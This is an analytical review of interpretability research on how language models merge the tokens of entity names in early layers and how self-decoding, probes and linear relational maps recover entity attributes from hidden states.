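A method that generates no text gives a similar answer. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) checked whether hidden states for the same entity lie close together and apart from those for other entities. They used about 160,000 sentences and five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B. In Llama-2 7B, the states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed in layer 0 but form separate groups by layer 8 of 32. Over the same layers, the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.38 to 0.87 for ambiguous names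 and from 0.30 to 0.81 for entities with several names.

Across the models, the separation is clearest at around 20 percent of the depth, where linear probes trained on the same states are also most accurate. I think this is stronger evidence than the traces because it involves no description prompt, placeholder or hand coding.

Sakata and colleagues, however, give the model more context than a bare name. They feed it each sentence twice and take the state from the second occurrence, so the state can draw on everything that follows the name in the sentence.

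For entities with several names, the separation is weaker at layers 16 and 32 than at layer 8. Placeholders cannot have caused this decline. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in the later layers interferes with the information about the entity. Some of the fall in the PopQA curves could therefore be real, although those curves already fall between layers 5 and 10.

Sakata and colleagues also tested self-decoding with a two-choice question, whether X refers to A or B (for example, San Diego or San Francisco), with the inserted state replacing X. On about 7,800 entities, Llama-2 13B did best with states from layer 4 of 40, choosing correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't recognize an entity, it recognized about 48 percent of them. This score doesn't depend on how a description is worded,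 and the best layer is again an early one, but even there the method seems to fail for many entities.

The closest replication on newer models gives a much less favorable result. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested nearly 2,000 names on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They changed the description prompt so that every example repeats the name, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and counted a success only when the model reproduced the full name. They tried every target layer but succeeded for only 12.9 percent of the names in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen.

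Two features of the test lower these numbers. The test requires reproducing the entity's name, which is harder than describing the entity, so "Fictional British secret agent" would count as a failure for James Bond. It also covers only the layers that the name has to pass through before the model can answer a particular question about the entity. On average, these end at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, so a name that became decodable at layer 12 would usually count as a failure too.

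*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to treat decoding the full name separately from identifying the entity. With Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, it recovers 93 percent of names exactly from the last token's state in a setup with context, but only 64 percent in one without. The paper concludes that the last token does not, in general, store the entire name. A state might therefore identify James Bond well enough to produce a description without containing the spelling of "James". The result of Hochman and colleagues is thus good evidence that the full name usually cannot be decoded in the early layers, but weaker evidence that the entity cannot be.

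Layer numbers from different models are easier to compare as fractions of total depth. The twelve traces resolve between 5 and 15 percent of the way through, and the separation of entities peaks at around 20 percent. These fractions may not hold across models, though, because combining the five or so tokens of a name might take a fixed number of layers regardless of depth. In a model with 100 layers, a fixed number would put resolution at around layer 5, and a fixed fraction would put it between layers 5 and 20. Apart from GPT-2, the models in these experiments have between 32 and 40 layers, which is too narrow a range to tell which is right. None of them has more than 13 billion parameters, and apparently no one has published a replication on a large current model.

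## How do the pieces of a name come together at its last token?

When Vicuna describes the socialite Paris Hilton from the state at "ton", that state must carry something from the rest of her name. It could hold a list of the earlier tokens, or a single code for the whole name, much as the embedding of "cat" stands for a word without listing its letters. It could also represent the person herself, whatever name the text used for her. The description is weak evidence for which of these the state holds, because a model that recovered only the words "Paris Hilton" could then write the same description.

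Researchers call the merging of tokens into larger units *detokenization*. Most of their experiments use ordinary words rather than names, because tokenizers split many of those too ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness" in one example), and because researchers can compare the merged state with the word's own token if it normally has one.

### Repeating a word from one vector

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) tested whether a single hidden state is enough to reproduce a word. The researchers ran Llama-2 7B on words that its tokenizer splits, each preceded by 100 tokens of its original context, and saved the state of the word's last token at every layer. They then ran the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with one saved state in place of X at the input. To succeed, the model had to generate all of the word's tokens, none of which appeared in the second prompt.

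The success rate climbs steeply from around layer 3 or 4. With states from layers 5 to 7 of 32, the model repeats the word in 64 percent of cases, and the rate is lower for later layers. It repeats 77.4 percent of the words from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for the words a model recognizes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. That may be right for some, but a failure with one fixed prompt and no trained mapping is weak evidence that a state lacks the word.

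They also split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the vocabulary embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece. At layer 15, this was the embedding of the original word for more than 80 percent of the words. The test uses no second prompt, so the pieces can't have been combined in a second pass. The result is also evidence that the state holds more than a list of tokens, because the model learned the embedding of a word like "cats" for the word as a whole.

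The two peaks lie about ten layers apart in the same model. The word sets differ, but the difference in readouts probably explains more of the gap. A repetition prompt can succeed with a partly formed state because the second pass completes it, whereas the comparison with embeddings requires the state to resemble an input embedding already.

The model can also use the merged states outside the repetition prompt. Kaplan and colleagues added them to Llama-2's vocabulary as new entries, using linear maps and a short training run that didn't change the model's own weights. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2 percent for the original. When the new entries started from the average of each word's token embeddings instead, accuracy was 47.3 percent.

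### What happens to the separate tokens?

If the state at the end of "Star Wars" contained a list of the name's tokens, a probe should be able to find "Star" in it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from hidden states. Each probe takes a state from one layer and predicts a token between three positions back and one position ahead by scoring every vocabulary entry. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text and tested them on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2 7B completes correctly.

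At the last subject token, the probes' accuracy falls sharply in the early layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. At "Wars", for example, they can no longer reliably identify "Wars" or "Star". The drop is much weaker at a subject's first and middle tokens and absent at tokens outside the subject. When the subject is a single token, the probes still identify the token before it nearly 100 percent of the time. Feucht and colleagues found the same sharp drop at the end of multi-token words and named entities in Wikipedia articles, and also in Llama-3 8B.

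They call this effect erasure, but some of the information must remain, because in the repetition experiment the same model, Llama-2 7B, could reproduce most split words from states at similar depths. The two results are consistent if the early layers replace the tokens with a code for the whole word. A linear probe trained on all kinds of text finds a token only if the model encodes it in much the same way everywhere. The model can recover the tokens from the code because it has learned how the word is spelled.

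Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score for how far a model treats a sequence of tokens as a unit. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token belongs to the sequence and $-1$ otherwise. A sequence therefore scores high when its tokens become hard to decode from one another's hidden states while the text before it stays decodable.

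Applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, the score produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2, of which 44.9 percent were multi-token words or named entities. It missed more than 98 percent of the words and entities in the articles. For Llama-3, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or entities. These included "Royal Navy", but the list also contained stock Wikipedia phrases such as "External links" and "may refer to:". If the score is right about these phrases, a model can treat a sequence as a unit even when it names nothing, so having a code for a name would not be enough to represent the entity.

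### How attention and the MLP combine the tokens

Some of the process is visible in a model's weights before it has read any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms. One of them depends almost entirely on which two tokens are involved:

$$T_{i,j,h} = \frac{e_i\, W_h\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

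The vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W_h$ is a matrix belonging to attention head $h$, and the $\sigma$ terms normalize the inputs. The researchers computed this term for every possible earlier token. When the current token is "Jackson", the earlier tokens with the highest scores in one head are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores separate frequent token pairs from others with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Other terms favor nearby positions.

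A "Jackson" that follows "Michael" therefore attends strongly to "Michael" in the first layer. This requires only that the two tokens often occur together, not any information about the singer. Kamoda and colleagues studied one layer of a 124-million-parameter model, and they analyzed where attention goes but not what the model does with the result. They don't explain how the model avoids merging a complete word with its neighbor. In Llama-2, Kaplan and colleagues found that the last token of a two-token word attends to the preceding token more than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, but less in layers 3 to 17.

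Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to test whether this early attention matters. They split single-token words in two and compared the last token's state near the end of Llama-2 7B with the intact word's state. The similarity is 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". Both end in "or", so the difference has to come from the first token.

They then took one attention output at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) and copied it from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53 percent of the gap to the successful word. As a control, they patched ordinary two-word sequences that share their last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both, the patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words and 6.2 percent for word pairs.

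So attention at this layer has a much larger effect when the tokens form one word. Its effect on "Michael Jackson" is hard to predict, because the name is made of two complete words. Busigin and Pinter excluded anything that the tokenizer always splits, since it has no single-token version to compare with, and they say proper names remain an open question.

To isolate the MLP, they used pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food". The attention output was nearly the same in both runs, and patching it closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the MLP output in the same layer closed 53 percent. In their account, attention brings in a signal about the earlier token and the MLP combines that signal with the current token.

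Kaplan and colleagues propose a similar division of work but describe the MLP as retrieving a stored word. In an experiment on words with typos, MLP outputs matched the correctly spelled word a few layers before the hidden state did. They then removed the matching MLP outputs while the model processed words split before a suffix, such as "eat" + "ing". The share of words that they could read from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference. This result partly follows from the design, because they used the same kind of readout to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them.

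A test of factual recall avoids that problem. The model had to complete "The capital of [country] is", with the country's name split in two. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 percent when Kaplan and colleagues removed the matching outputs, and to 74 percent when they removed random ones. The early merging of a name's pieces evidently affects later recall.

Busigin and Pinter reject discrete retrieval because the similarity to the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold, when they multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. But scaling down the output of a lookup could also weaken its effect gradually. Varying the MLP's *input* and checking whether its output jumps from one word to another would be more informative. So far, the evidence that the MLP matters is much stronger than the evidence about whether it looks words up or composes them.

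Their longer splits help explain the right-to-left order in the trace for Diana. When three-token words differ only in the middle token, the last position has most of the information needed by layer 3, but when they differ only in the first token, this takes until layer 5. Intermediate positions pass on part of the first token's information, which takes extra layers. The same could happen in a name.

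Across the twelve models tested, detokenization took between one and ten layers, and the number varied mainly with how the model encodes position. Models with rotary embeddings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Depth and parameter count did not explain the difference. These results favor the view that assembling a name's tokens takes a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed fraction of the model's depth, but the largest models had only about 7 billion parameters, and identifying the entity may take further steps.

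### From words to names

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, the researchers ask a model to reproduce names from news text. They insert the state of a name's last token as if it were an input embedding, followed by a trained vector $\theta_\ell$, which they call a task vector. The model's weights stay fixed. For each layer $\ell$, they choose the $\theta_\ell$ that maximizes

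$$\sum \log P(\text{name} \mid h_\ell, \theta_\ell)$$

over the training examples. The task vector replaces a written instruction such as "repeat this word", and it is the same for every name.

Without the surrounding text, the best models reproduce up to 65 percent of the names exactly. A control shows that this isn't a general ability to list the preceding tokens. The researchers trained new task vectors for random three-token sequences from the same texts, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9 percent of those.

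A stricter baseline is the embedding of the last token, before any layer has run. Phi-2 reproduces 33 percent of names from this embedding alone. Some of these names are single tokens, and the endings of the others are probably enough to identify them. Phi-2's best result is 64 percent, so the layers add about 31 percentage points, and this gain is a better measure of how much of the name they bring together.

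A name's frequency in a large training corpus matters more than its length in tokens. According to the poster for *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, models reproduce very frequent names regardless of length but often fail on rare ones, even though a single vector has room for them. Starting from random noise, the researchers could train a vector that made the model produce almost any name of reasonable length. Attention can copy a rare name from earlier text, so the model has little reason to store it in one state, which would explain why Phi-2 does so much better once the text is available. A poor description of a rare entity may therefore mean that the model never stored the name at its last token.

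Averaging the states of all of a name's tokens makes the name easier to reproduce but makes facts about the entity it names harder to recover. "Cleaning" the state with a trained linear map has the same two effects. In one test, the researchers trained another linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's state into the state of its country, from which the model then generated the country's name. This worked in up to 74 percent of cases, and the unmodified last-token states gave better results than the averaged or cleaned ones.

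Decoding "Eiffel Tower" from a state therefore shows that this one vector preserves the name's identity, but not that it contains "France", since the second pass could have added "France" itself.

### Names that were never written

A decoded name that appears nowhere in the input is better evidence of reference than a repeated phrase. A model could repeat "City of Lights" from a code for the phrase alone, but producing "Paris" requires a connection between the phrase and the city. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* introduces the Entity Lens, which can reveal such names by applying the task vectors to the state of every token in a text. For the input "The City of Lights iconic landmark", Phi-2's states yield both "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower".

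In a version that uses the same task vector throughout, the researchers print the output for the embeddings and six of the 32 layers. "City of Lights" appears at each printed layer from 6 to 26, but "Paris" appears only at layers 26 and 32. Since the decoding model and the task vector don't change between layers, the later states must differ in a way that favors the city's name. But these layers are far above those where names seem to resolve, and late states lean toward predicting the next words, which could plausibly include "Paris" or "Eiffel Tower". The example shows that Phi-2 connects the phrase with the city, but is weak evidence that the phrase's last token refers to Paris in early layers.

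The paper's random sample of failures, taken from layer 15, may be more informative about what the states contain:

| Name in the text | Name generated | What the state may have preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Lahd | Hlad | pieces of the spelling, without their order |
| IGLS | GLIS | pieces of the spelling, without their order |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | an Italian in football |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | a South Korean footballer |
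| Major | John Major | the British politician |
| Rangoon | Yangon | the city |

All six count as errors because the test requires the exact wording. In the first two, the model seems to have had the pieces but no known name to match them to. The footballer examples suggest the opposite problem, a state that records what kind of person the text mentions but not which one. "John Major" and "Yangon" are correct apart from their wording, although John Major's first name could have appeared earlier in the text, and the city's two names share most of their letters.

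The clustering experiment by Sakata and colleagues provides broader evidence. States for different names of the same entity moved close together in the early layers. We would have no reason to expect this if each name only had its own separate code, although the rest of the sentence may explain some of the clustering. Still, for well-known entities, the last token probably carries more than a code for the name well before the layers where "Paris" appears in Phi-2.

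## When do an entity's attributes become decodable, and does decoding beat a trained probe?

A hidden state that identifies Spain may or may not also contain its capital, Madrid. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J can decode such attributes from its own hidden states, and trained a probe on the same states for comparison. Self-decoding did better than the probe on six of twelve relations, worse on one and tied on five. The probe, however, had handicaps unrelated to depth. Self-decoding did best with states from early layers, but this may not mean that GPT-J has a country's currency or a company's CEO available soon after reading the name, because self-decoding had an advantage in those layers that doesn't depend on the attribute being there.

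### Twelve relations in GPT-J

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) compiled facts for 47 relations, from the capitals of countries to the past tenses of verbs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the factual and commonsense relations. They kept a fact only if GPT-J could already produce it, and a relation only if at least 15 facts remained. This left 1,453 facts in 12 relations.

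For each fact, they decoded the subject's state from five Wikipedia sentences with a relational prompt and counted a success at any target layer.

The probe is a logistic regression, trained separately for each layer, with one class for each object that occurs in the training data. Because some relations had few facts, the researchers used three-fold cross-validation. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been the test set once.

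The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the twelve relations, averaged over source layers. The ± values are standard deviations across layers.

| Relation | Probe | Self-decoding | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company CEO | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 | self-decoding |
| Country currency | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 51.0 ± 8.9 | self-decoding |
| Food from country | 5.1 ± 3.7 | 63.8 ± 11.3 | self-decoding |
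| Substance phase (solid, liquid, gas) | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 | self-decoding |
| Product by company | 58.9 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 10.7 | tie |
| Position in a sport | 75.9 ± 9.1 | 72.2 ± 7.2 | tie |
| Star constellation | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 | tie |
| Object superclass | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 | probe |

Self-decoding also beat the trained probe on the outside color of fruits and what tools are used for. The other two ties were on the inside color of fruits and the sport an athlete plays.

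The wins and the loss are statistically significant, but the test treats each layer as a separate observation. It compares the two methods' accuracy at each layer and checks whether the average difference could be zero. (The paper's appendix mentions a 40-layer model, but its p-values fit GPT-J's 28 layers.) These 28 observations are far from independent, because neighboring layers contain nearly the same vectors and the facts are the same at every layer. A tiny p-value shows that one method was consistently ahead across layers on these facts, but it is little evidence that the lead would hold for other countries or companies.

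### How accuracy changes with depth

Self-decoding consistently beats the probe in the early layers and matches or beats it in the middle layers. Nearly all the cases where it does worse are in late layers. Hussein and colleagues plot the curves for eight tasks and report that self-decoding leads in the early layers on seven of them, while the probe leads at some later layers on four.

According to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the late decline occurs because late states shift toward the next token, which makes an attribute harder for the model to access if it isn't about to appear in the text. They suggest that a more expressive mapping than the identity might still recover the attribute, but leave this for future work.

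Each cell in their heatmaps gives the success rate for one fixed pair of source and target layers, such as a state from layer 8 inserted at layer 5. The rates are highest when both layers are early to middle. They fall when the source layer is late, which the authors attribute to the shift toward the next token. They also fall when the target layer is late, which the authors attribute to placeholder contamination. A late target layer also leaves fewer layers in which to retrieve the fact, so contamination may not be the whole explanation.

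The decline at late source layers also has a second possible cause, the mismatch between a late state and an early target layer. Barez and colleagues call this kind of mismatch an out-of-distribution problem. Inserting the state at a late layer avoids most of the mismatch, but then the placeholder can affect the result. Every target layer has at least one of these problems, so the decline is weak evidence that the attribute is no longer there.

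The early lead is easier to explain, at least for short names. Suppose "Spain" is a single token. If its state from layer 1, which is still close to the embedding, replaces the x in "The largest city in x" at the first layer, GPT-J continues almost as if the prompt were "The largest city in Spain". The test includes only facts that GPT-J can produce, so the output will very likely be "Madrid". The inserted state only has to identify Spain, which the state of a one-token name does before the first layer has run, so it need not contain anything about Madrid.

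The same reasoning applies to longer names once the state combines their tokens. Success at an early layer therefore shows that the state identifies the subject well enough for GPT-J to look up the fact in the remaining layers. The probe doesn't have those layers, so it has to find the currency in the state itself, using only what it learned from other countries.

### The probe's handicaps

Six of the twelve relations had fewer than 40 facts. Four of them must be the two fruit-color relations, currencies and foods, because the dataset lists at most 36 facts for each. The other two are probably phases and tools, the next smallest. If so, self-decoding won on five of the six small relations, while on the six larger ones it won once, lost once and tied four times. A linear classifier learning thousands of weights per class from a couple of dozen examples will usually do badly, whatever the hidden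 states contain.

Among the larger relations, decoding beats the probe only on company CEOs, where the probe has a different problem. It can only predict objects that appear in its training data, and nearly every company has its own CEO. If Satya Nadella appears only in the test set, the probe has no class for him and will get the answer wrong.

The same problem affects every example for capitals. In an appendix, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report seven more relations on which the probe scored zero at every layer, including capitals, where self-decoding scored 61.6 percent, and largest cities, where it scored 67.8 percent. They attribute the zeros to too few training examples and reasonably leave these relations out of the main comparison. But more countries would not have helped with capitals, since no two countries in such a list have the same capital.

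Currencies show how much this can matter in the main comparison. The experiment used 83 sentences and 14 currencies, according to Ghandeharioun and colleagues' summary for Google Research. At five sentences per country, this makes about 17 countries. At least 11 of them must then have a currency that no other country in the set uses, which leaves at most six for which the probe could have seen the right answer during training:

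$$\frac{6}{17} \approx 35\%$$

This assumes that all the sentences about each country were on the same side of the split, as the zeros for capitals suggest. The probe's 17.7 percent is therefore about half of its best possible score, rather than a fifth or less of the facts that a linear method could in principle extract.

The probe roughly matched self-decoding or came out slightly ahead on relations where many subjects share the same answers, such as the few positions shared by hundreds of athletes or a manufacturer shared by many products. Substance phase is an exception, since it has only three answers and self-decoding still won clearly. But with three possible answers and 28 target layers, self-decoding is likely to produce the right one by chance. Its accuracy there also varies by only 1.7 points across source layers, compared with 7 points or more on most other relations, as one would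 expect if the right word often came up regardless of the inserted state.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* later repeated the test for six of the relations on Llama 3.1 8B, which gives some idea of how much the choice of layers contributes. When a correct answer from any target layer counted, self-decoding got an average of 38 percent right across the relations and source layers 1 to 15. With layer 15 as the only source layer and the first layer as the only target, this fell to about 10 percent. For the sport that an athlete plays, it fell from 73 to 16 percent. Part of the drop must come from the pair of layers, because a state from layer 15 fits poorly at the first layer. The rest comes from having only one attempt, as the probe did in the original comparison, instead of one per target layer.

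Filtering for known facts also favors self-decoding, because the filter uses almost the same prompt as the test, with the entity's name where the test inserts a vector. Self-decoding could therefore reach 100 percent on every relation in principle, while the probe's limit depends on how often answers repeat.

Self-decoding is more practical than a trained probe when there are many possible answers and few labeled examples. The comparison shows that, from the early layers on, the last subject token often carries enough information for GPT-J to produce the fact with further computation. It does not show that self-decoding detects attributes at an earlier layer than a well-trained probe would. Testing whether the fact is already present in the early layers requires a method that adds less computation.

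### Linear relational embedding

Hernandez and colleagues approximate the model's own recall instead of training a classifier. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the hidden state at "Davis" after some middle layer, and $o$ the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model does in between, including the processing of "plays the", is a complicated function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. Their hypothesis is that, for a given relation, one affine map can replace this function for all subjects:

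$$F(s, c) \approx \beta W s + b$$

They call the map a linear relational embedding, after a scheme that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2001. To estimate it, they take eight facts of the same relation and compute the Jacobian of $F$ for each one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each component of $o$ for a small change in each component of $s$. The average over the eight facts gives $W$ and $b$:

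$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i,\,c_i} \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big(F(s_i, c_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i,\,c_i} s_i\Big)$$

Estimates based on small changes understate how much $o$ differs between two actual subjects, so the researchers multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J on all relations.

Hernandez and colleagues then apply the map to new subjects and check whether it leads to the same next token as the full model. The share of matches, which they call faithfulness, exceeds 60 percent for almost half of the 47 relations. It is about 84 percent for capitals and 78 percent for sports, but only 41 percent for people's occupations. For company CEOs it stays below 6 percent at every layer, although GPT-J named the CEO correctly for 69 companies. The relations that fit worst mostly have people or companies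 as their objects. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. They compare only the first token of the object, so a match on "New" would count as a match on "New York".

The map does much worse on the subject's raw embedding, so the early layers must add or rearrange something that makes the attribute easier to read. The map still works about as well on states from prompts that contain only the subject. This matters because the prompts used to estimate the map begin with seven other facts of the same kind, from which the model could have inferred the relation before it reached the subject.

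It is not obvious why a linear map can replace many nonlinear layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the success of linear readouts has largely been described rather than explained, and proposes an explanation based on the transformer's architecture. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms in GPT-J and Llama 7B, multiplying by the average Jacobian works almost as well without the constant $b$ as with it. Entities seem to need more, since faithfulness was low when Hernandez and colleagues left out $W$ and only added a constant vector, or decoded the subject's state directly.

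They also ran the map backward. To make GPT-J write that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they compute the change

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $o'$ is the final state for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. With the edited state in place, the model continues with "guitar live with his band". Such edits succeeded in 81 percent of cases on average across relations. A probe provides no such evidence that the model uses the direction it has found. But the edited state is by construction an approximation of Cat Stevens's, so a success does not show that the model stores the instrument separately from the musician.

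In another test, the researchers tried to mislead GPT-J with false statements, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. GPT-J output the correct object in only 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts. The linear map, applied to the hidden state at the subject's last mention, ranked the correct object first in 54 percent. An attribute can therefore be decodable from the subject's state even when the model outputs something else.

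### Where over depth the linear map works

For the sport that an athlete plays, faithfulness is good from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then drops sharply. For other relations, it also rises up to some layer and then drops. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that late layers switch modes, erasing facts about the subject to make room for the next token. To support this, they removed the words between subject and object, so that "basketball" came directly after "LeBron James", and accuracy then kept improving through the late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite this result to support their own explanation.

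The drop could also happen without erasure. In "LeBron James plays the sport of", the state at "James" affects the answer only through attention from later tokens. If attention has copied the relevant information to those tokens by layer 17, changing the state at layer 20 no longer affects the answer. The derivatives are then close to zero, and a map built from them fails even if the state still contains "basketball". Without the intervening words, the model predicts the sport at "James", so the state there affects the answer up to the last layer.

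The probes can help decide between these explanations because they don't depend on whether the model still uses a state. They overtake self-decoding in the late layers, whereas they should fail there too if those layers erased the attributes. At least for the relations where this happens, the attribute probably remains in the late states in a form that a second forward pass can't easily use.

In the middle layers, the linear map gives better evidence than self-decoding that the state encodes an attribute, because it does much less computation on the state. The early layers are harder to interpret, because a poor linear readout at layer 3 could mean either that the attribute is absent or that the state encodes it in a way no linear map can read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues favor nonlinear encoding, but their results are equally consistent with the attribute being absent, since self-decoding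 can succeed in both cases.

### What each method assumes about the encoding

All three methods have results for capitals, sports and CEOs in GPT-J:

| Relation | Probe | Linear relational embedding | Self-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country capital | 0 | 84–87 | 61.6 |
| Sport that an athlete plays | 53.8 | 78–81 | 46.3 |
| Company CEO | 5.0 | below 6 | 47.8 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. The linear map uses a layer chosen for each relation, while the other two scores are averages over all layers, and the map's ranges come from different wordings of the prompt. The differences for capitals and CEOs are still large enough to interpret.

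Probing assumes that each answer has its own direction in the hidden state and that directions learned from some subjects carry over to others. The probe contains no facts about a new subject, so if it predicts a goalkeeper's position correctly, the information must come from the state (possibly through a correlated attribute such as nationality). Its failures are much less informative. A linear map estimated from only eight countries predicts most of the other capitals correctly, so the probe's score of zero on capitals comes from the classes missing from its training data.

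The linear map assumes that one matrix and one vector work for every subject of a relation. It returns a vector that the model's output layer can turn into any token, so it can produce capitals that were not among the eight examples. But the map itself may hold some of the facts. A large matrix can store pairs of subjects and objects if the subjects' states are distinct enough, and Hernandez and colleagues derive their matrix from the weights of a model that has learned those pairs. If an attention head links "France" to "Paris" in its parameters, as Geva and colleagues found that heads frequently do, the map could include that link, and the state would then only need to identify France.

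A full forward pass assumes almost nothing about the encoding except that the remaining layers can use the inserted vector. This is why self-decoding reaches 47.8 percent on CEOs, where the linear map fails and missing classes don't explain the failure. The state of "Microsoft" might encode Satya Nadella nonlinearly, or it might encode only the company, with later layers supplying the name. The CEO result is the strongest evidence that self-decoding can extract what linear methods can't, but it doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

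### Probes and decoders on newer models

The missing classes are not an inherent limitation of probes. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains an affine map from the subject's state $s_\ell$ to the vector that the model's output layer uses for the first token of the answer, $D_{t_o}$. The training minimizes

$$1 - \cos\big(W_r s_\ell + b_r,\; D_{t_o}\big)$$

for each relation $r$. Since every token in the vocabulary has such a vector, a probe of this kind can in principle name a capital that never occurred in training. The researchers found a linearly decodable signal in all five models they tested, among them Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, and for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They conclude that the subject's state encodes attributes linearly, in the directions the model uses for output.

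Self-decoding has done less well on newer models. On the six relations that were repeated, it averaged about 52 percent in GPT-J, but 38 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 27 percent in Ministral 8B. The later test covers only source layers 1 to 15, where the method should work best, so the narrower range of layers probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences in the models or the choice of facts might explain it.

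Training the decoder helps considerably. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about inserted hidden states, which should also reduce the out-of-distribution problem. On the same six relations in Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained this way averaged 64 percent. However, it receives the states of every token in the source text, and a model that sees only the text does equally well.

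The closest thing to a second comparison between self-decoding and a probe uses invented people whose attributes the researchers had taught to Llama 3.1 8B. The probe did about as well as self-decoding on three of six attributes and worse on the other three. Because the researchers again counted self-decoding as correct if it succeeded at any target layer, the result doesn't clearly favor either method.

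## Does the description report the hidden state or the decoder's own knowledge?

Suppose a researcher inserts the hidden state at "Spain" into the prompt "The capital of x", and the decoder (the model that turns the inserted state into text) writes "Madrid". If the state identified only the country, the decoder must have supplied the capital from its own weights. Testing this requires removing the state or making it disagree with what the decoder has learned.

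In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (posted in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether descriptions of hidden states convey privileged information. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They gave Patchscopes a single state and the trained LatentQA decoder the states of all tokens.

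### How much the text alone gives away

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B receives no hidden states and instead reads the source text and the question as ordinary text. It averages 64 percent accuracy on the six attribute relations that Li and colleagues repeated from the GPT-J experiment, the same as the LatentQA decoder and higher than the 38 percent for Patchscopes. Ministral 8B gets 68 percent right from the text alone and 61 percent with LatentQA.

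The 38 percent score for Patchscopes is unreliable. It rose to 49 percent when Li and colleagues ran the insertions one after another instead of in parallel on separate GPUs. They attributed the change to non-determinism. A score that varies by 11 points with the same model, prompts and data needs to be measured over repeated runs. Even at 49 percent, Patchscopes does worse than the text alone.

The decoders may still be using the hidden states despite this result. The source text contains the subject's name, and a model that has learned the fact can answer from the name. A decoder that recovered only the name from a hidden state could therefore score as high as the best method did, so these six relations can't show whether a state contains the attribute.

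The second test checks how much of the text a model can recover from the states. Li and colleagues trained inversion models to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset for web search. Reconstructions from the states of all tokens are nearly verbatim, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. From a single token's state, the best inversion model scores only 13.

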